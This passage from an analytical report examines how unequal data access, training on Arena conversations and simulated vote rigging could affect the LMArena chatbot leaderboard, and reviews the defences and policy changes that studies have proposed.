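An unequal share of the data matters more if a company can use it to win votes. To test this, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, the base for one of Cohere's Command models, on about 166,000 example conversations each. The first copy's examples included none from Arena battles, while the second's included 30% and the third's 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

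They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. For each prompt, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether the copy or Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the better answer. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
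| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain of "up to 112%" in the paper's abstract is relative. The model's win rate against Llama rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, or about 26 percentage points, which took it from clearly losing to drawing level. Most of the improvement came with the first 30% of Arena data.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result does not support a claim about the Arena. The objection is right about the size of the gain, since nobody entered the three copies in the Arena and a 112% gain on ArenaHard can't be converted into Arena points. But LMArena's researchers built ArenaHard to predict Arena rankings, and its results correlate with them at 98.6%, so it would be surprising if a gain this large brought none with human voters. The correlation could weaken, however, once developers train for the test, because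 training might raise a model's scores from the AI judge, GPT-4o, more than its scores from people.

Singh and colleagues read the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model had adapted to the Arena without getting better in general. The experiment doesn't establish this. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and a model could get much better at conversation without knowing more facts. A fairer comparison would have replaced the Arena data with real conversations from another source. If those had helped as much, the benefit would come from training on ordinary users' requests, which is useful well beyond the Arena.

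The result is also hard to apply to the largest companies. By the paper's estimate, they could have had five to ten times as much Arena data as the experiment used, and they could gain more from it. But a company with a popular chatbot already has a vast number of its own users' conversations, so the Arena's might add little. The experiment may be a better guide to what a small laboratory misses by having less Arena data.

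### Repeated prompts, and who used the data

People often ask the same things on the live Arena, which may make it easier to prepare for even though, unlike ArenaHard, it gets new prompts every day. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025, 7.3% of the December prompts came up again word for word in January. Counting close paraphrases raises this to 9%. Within a single month, about a fifth of prompts were duplicates on average.

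Fewer than 10% of prompts returned the next month, so a company with one month's prompts has seen only a small part of the next month's test. Memorising answers would therefore help a model only a little. Knowing the general mix of questions is probably more useful. Arena users ask many puzzle and programming questions, and one release of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

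Singh and colleagues think providers probably use the data to gain an advantage, but neither they nor the later studies discussed here show which companies have trained on it. Training on the data would not break LMArena's rules, since its mid-2025 policy offered data to "model providers who wish to improve their models".

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026), a later study of the leaderboard's history, found that developers improved most in the categories where they trailed their competitors. This is consistent with companies using Arena data to find and target their weak spots, but does not prove that they did. They may instead have been fixing weaknesses that their own customers complained about, and a low score usually leaves more room to improve. The study also found that developers kept their particular strengths even as the top of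 the table became more crowded.

### Letting everyone prepare

Training for a leaderboard may be a sensible response to its rewards. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) describes a game in which each developer's model has some underlying quality, and the developer can pay to train it specifically for the benchmark. Higher ranks bring larger rewards, so a developer has a reason to do this if overtaking the next model costs less than the extra reward. Its rival then has a reason to respond.

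They prove that this contest can have a stable outcome only if nobody does any special training. Stable here means a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would want to change on its own. In any such outcome the better models rank higher, so the weakest model comes last and its developer wastes whatever it spends. Once that developer spends nothing, the next-weakest model can keep its place without spending anything, and the same reasoning applies to each model above it. But if even one developer could then profitably overtake the model ranked just above its own, spending nothing is not stable either, and the game has no such equilibrium.

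Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called "tune-before-test", in which the organisers train every model on the same benchmark data before testing it. Because extra training brings diminishing gains, a developer must then do far more of it to get ahead. They estimated the effect for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without common training, 18 additional training steps were enough to change the order of two models, but after 3,000 common steps it would take 384,668. The larger number is an extrapolation from fitted curves, and the theory leaves out noisy scores and uncertainty about what rivals are doing.

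Arena would struggle to use this method because it would have to fine-tune every model itself, and companies do not hand over the weights of their leading proprietary models. Giving everyone the data would be a simpler way to even out preparation. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) argues that LMArena should release all of it, because a limit on future collection would let companies keep what they already have. He expects that with so much public data available, any extra data a rich laboratory could collect would be less useful.

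Dominguez-Olmedo's proposal would help small laboratories most. He accepts that everyone will train for the Arena and sees this as an advantage, since it would force people to consider how much a high rank should matter to them. It would also make the leaderboard a poorer guide to how models perform with users whose questions differ from those of Arena visitors.

### What LMArena has changed

LMArena has improved its retirement notices. Since 15 June 2025 its policy has promised a public list of all models retired from battles, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) directs readers to the updates on GitHub. But the criteria for retirement are now looser. The October 2026 policy drops the 3,000-vote minimum and lets Arena retire a model if "multiple" providers offer cheaper and strictly better ones. Arena has not adopted separate quotas for open models.

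The same policy describes the sampling of public models as "typically uniform", with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience. The April 2026 version gave an example of these adjustments, "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models", which the October version omits. Both versions reserve at least 20% of battles for public models only. Unreleased models can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles, so companies that test many variants can collect many prompts.

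LMArena came close to doing part of what Dominguez-Olmedo had asked for on data. It promised that from 1 July 2025 it would publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, but only some of the prompts and answers. The 2026 policies no longer include this promise and say that Arena releases "a fraction" of the data it collects. They also drop the earlier 20% limit on the votes Arena shares with providers of unreleased models, and say only that these providers receive "conversation data".

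The mix of prompts has changed again. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles that it starts in the middle of ordinary one-to-one chats. Arena says these battles contain longer and harder prompts and more programming. It corrects the scores for two biases it found in the new votes. Scores for models retired before these battles began in March are still based on the older mix of prompts.

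## Can a small number of votes change the ranking?

Private testing and uneven sampling depend on decisions by providers and LMArena, but anyone who can open the website can try "vote rigging", which means casting votes to change a model's rank rather than to report a preference. The rigger might work for a provider, but could also be a fan or a gambler with money on the result, and the company that gains may not know about it.

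In 2024 two research groups privately warned the Arena's organisers that a voter could often work out which model had written an answer, which weakens the protection that anonymous battles should give against rigging. Both groups ran simulations on the Arena's public vote records to estimate how far such a voter could move the ranking. Neither cast rigged votes on the live site.

### Moving a model that took no part in the battle

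The simplest way to rig the ranking is to wait for the target model to appear and then vote for it. But with more than 190 models in the Arena, any one of them appears in only about 1% of battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that gaining a single place this way takes more than 10,000 battles. It also shows that votes in the other 99% of battles can help, because a vote can change the rank of a model that wasn't in the battle.

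Suppose models A, B and C have fought 100 battles in each pairing. A and B split theirs evenly, but B beat C 60 times and A beat C 59 times, so B ranks just above A. A rigger who wants to promote A is then shown two battles between B and C, and votes for C both times. B's record against C falls to 60 wins in 102, or 58.8%, below A's 59%. A moves into first place without fighting another battle, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates all the scores together.

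To measure the effect, Min and colleagues took about 1.7 million public votes on 129 models, added simulated rigged votes and recalculated the scores. For a target that started in 92nd place, the gains were:

| Battles the rigger takes part in | Places gained by voting only when the target appears | Places gained by voting in every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
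| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

In another test, votes on other models raised the target by five or six places, even though the target appeared in no new battles.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" claims in its abstract that "only hundreds of new votes" can improve a model's ranking. That is plausible for a single place where scores are crowded, but the gains in the paper's table took at least 1,000 votes per place. In the most striking example, Microsoft's Phi-3-small climbed 15 places after about 27,000 new votes, or 1.6% of the total.

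The figures in the table also depend on the rigger always knowing which models are answering. In a more realistic simulation, with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, the rigger had to guess, and two versions of the indirect strategy gained five and three places on average. Even 100,000 honest votes cast at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place.

Min and colleagues tried several defences. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one of the crudest strategies. A statistical test for unusual voting patterns caught only some riggers. They also tried discarding votes that strongly contradicted the existing scores. The strictest setting rejected any win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, but the indirect strategies still gained six or seven places, down from nine or ten.

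That last filter would also discard legitimate votes. If a model really wins a quarter of its battles against a stronger rival, the filter would remove all of its new wins and make the rival look unbeatable.

### The price of an attack

The other group, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), included Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang of the Arena team. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, they estimated that roughly a thousand votes could alter the leaderboard. They counted only the votes a rigger casts after spotting the target model, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the 10,000 battles per place above. In their simulation, moving an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first took 696 votes and about 45,000 battles. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 battles.

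Models near the bottom were easier to move up, mainly because they had received fewer votes. On average, they needed 30% as many rigged votes as the top models to climb a few places.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues express the cost of an attack as a sum of three parts:

cost = (N/m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × cost per action + cost of learning to recognise the target

Here N is the number of actions the attack requires and m is the number each account can take before the site blocks it. With no defences, one account could take every action and the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for the last part. That estimate is for an unprotected site, and the Arena has always had some defences.

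The formula also shows what each defence contributes. If an attack takes 45,000 battles and the site allows 100 per account, the attacker needs 450 accounts. Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, and a CAPTCHA (a test meant to stop bots) adds a cost to every action. In January 2025 the Arena already had Cloudflare bot protection, limits on how fast people could use the site, and a system for detecting malicious users. The team was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA. A drawback of logins is that people may use the site differently when they aren't anonymous.

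The researchers also tested a defence in which the site publishes slightly altered scores. A rigger who voted in line with the public ranking to pass as an ordinary voter would reproduce the alterations and stand out. Larger alterations catch more riggers but make the published ranking less accurate, which is a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to publish one. Huang, Nasr and colleagues aim to make rigging expensive, and they accept that no defence would stop an attacker rich enough to hire many real people.

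### Two votes out of 57,477

A few votes can change the ranking even if nobody tries to rig it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for small sets of existing votes whose removal would change the order. In an early Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two (0.003%) swapped the top two models, and removing three changed which model came fifth.

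The top two were both versions of GPT-4. In the two votes, the second-placed version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley-Terry model gives a favourite very little chance of losing to such weak opponents, so each defeat lowered its score much more than a loss to a close rival would have.

The two versions of GPT-4 were so close that the votes could not settle which was better. This is not evidence of fraud. The two votes may well have been honest, and an outside attacker cannot delete other people's votes. The researchers also picked the most influential votes out of tens of thousands, and removing two at random would almost never change the ranking. The same method changed the top team in a basketball dataset by dropping 17 of 109,892 NBA games, and that is not evidence that the games were fixed.

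The ranking on MT-bench, a test with 80 prepared questions and expert judges, was much harder to change. Changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the carefully prepared questions and expert judges explain the difference. But MT-bench compared only six models, and wider gaps between their scores could explain it just as well.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the analysis to added and reversed votes. In the same Arena dataset, reversing three votes or adding nine was enough to change the top model. These numbers are not exact minimums, because the paper's search needed five removals where the earlier one had needed two. Adding the nine votes would also be harder on the real site, because the Arena chooses which models meet,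 whereas the simulated attacker could choose them.

The ranking held up better under a stricter test, in which a lower model had to overtake the one above it by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Across seven datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes on average. For 22nd place in the Arena data, the number of votes that had to be removed rose from 2 to 19. Readers who treat models with overlapping intervals as tied are therefore harder to mislead, even though the Arena no longer ranks models that way.

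A leaderboard could also state how much rigging each of its claims can withstand. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculates such limits for pairs of models, using 1.8 million Arena votes. If one model leads another by 100 wins in their direct battles, that lead survives 99 forged votes for the trailing model, or 49 reversed votes, since each reversal cuts the lead by two. The published limits would be somewhat lower, to allow for chance in the honest votes.

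### An old weakness in elections

*Leaderboard Hacking*, from November 2026, traces the problem to the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival placed below it. A candidate's total is therefore the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all voters. The Bradley-Terry model also ranks language models by their total number of wins when every pair has met equally often.

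A well-known flaw of Borda elections is that adding a candidate with no chance of winning can change the winner. Suppose 55 voters prefer B to A and 45 prefer A to B, so B wins. Then C joins the race. The 55 rank the candidates B, A, C, and the 45 rank them A, C, B. With two points for each first place and one for each second, A gets 55 + 90 = 145 points and B gets 110. A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

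The study tested three ways of exploiting this kind of weakness, using about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models:

| Method | Scale of the manipulation | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic votes | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Inserted copies of another model | Up to 10 copies | 15 places |
| Skewed prompts | Up to 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
| Copies and skewed prompts together | Both of the above | 45 places |

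Strategic voting works much as in the example with models A, B and C. With 10,000 votes, it moved 23 of the 55 models up by more than ten places, and eight models reached the top five. But 10,000 votes is about a tenth of the dataset. Smaller gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

Providers, but not voters, can raise a target model's rank by inserting copies of a model that beats the target's rivals but loses to the target, rather than copies of their own model. One model rose from 19th place to 4th this way, though gains of one to seven places were more typical.

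A manipulator can change the ranking with honest votes by skewing the prompts. They ask questions of a kind that the target model handles unusually well, then vote for the better answer. When the researchers added battles in Hungarian, Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th. As few as 500 prompts could change a model's rank. This method is awkward for the Arena because a community of Hungarian users who had never heard of Reka could produce the same effect by accident.

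The 45-place gain is an extreme case. Only nine models rose by more than ten places when the researchers combined copies with skewed prompts. Some models are much easier to move than others, especially those just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores. The strategic-voting results also depend on the rigger being able to identify the models. In the study's tests, guesses were right more than 80% of the time for most open-weight models, but only 40 to 50% of the time for proprietary ones.

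### Why a bigger leaderboard is harder to move

The researchers repeated their tests with vote totals ranging from a quarter of the original to twice the original. Rigging the same share of the votes moved models by about the same number of places, so the number of rigged votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. The Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. If 2,000 rigged votes out of 100,000 raise a model two or three places, the same gain on the main leaderboard would take about 100,000 rigged votes.

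That estimate goes far beyond the dataset sizes the study tested, and the larger test sets reused existing votes. A newly listed model may also be easier to move, even on a leaderboard with many votes, because it has few votes of its own. The Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have around 100,000 votes, and their rankings are probably about as easy to change as those in the study's dataset.

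Each method needs a different defence. *Leaderboard Hacking* proposes countering inserted copies with a scoring rule from Nauru's elections, where first place on a ballot earns one point, second place half a point and third place a third. Wins among weak candidates then count for little. A partial version of this weighting reduced the largest gain that copies produced from 15 places to 8. However, the average model's best gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places, so the change prevents very large jumps but not small ones.

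To correct for skewed prompts, the study suggests grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. Someone would have to choose the groups, and manipulators could look for categories the organisers had not thought of. Equal weights would also count a rarely used language as much as English, so the ranking would no longer reflect what visitors ask. The study also describes a method for reducing the effect of near-identical battles, but gives no test results for it.

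It recommends more conventional measures against strategic voting: verifying voters, looking for people whose votes always help the same model, and stopping users from viewing many battles without voting. These measures work less well if the rigging is spread across a large group or mixed with honest votes.

### Has anyone rigged the Arena?

None of these studies found real vote rigging, but none was designed to look for it. In a January 2025 note included in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' paper, the Arena team said it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". This is only modestly reassuring, because careful rigging would be hard to notice. An anonymous forum user claims to have rigged votes and made money by betting on the result. LMArena replied that its safeguards filter out such votes, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

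Betting gives outsiders a motive to rig the ranking. According to Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, people can bet on the website Polymarket on which company's model will top the Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. Someone rigging it would need to keep a model in first place only until then.

Castle sells protection against bots and has a reason to stress the danger, but a case from the music business shows that the timing problem is real. In June 2026 the betting site Kalshi paid out on a song reaching first place in a Spotify chart. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Nobody has shown that gamblers were behind the streams. Castle also acknowledges that the academic studies do not establish what it would cost to rig the Arena today, because the Arena's defences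 change the cost.
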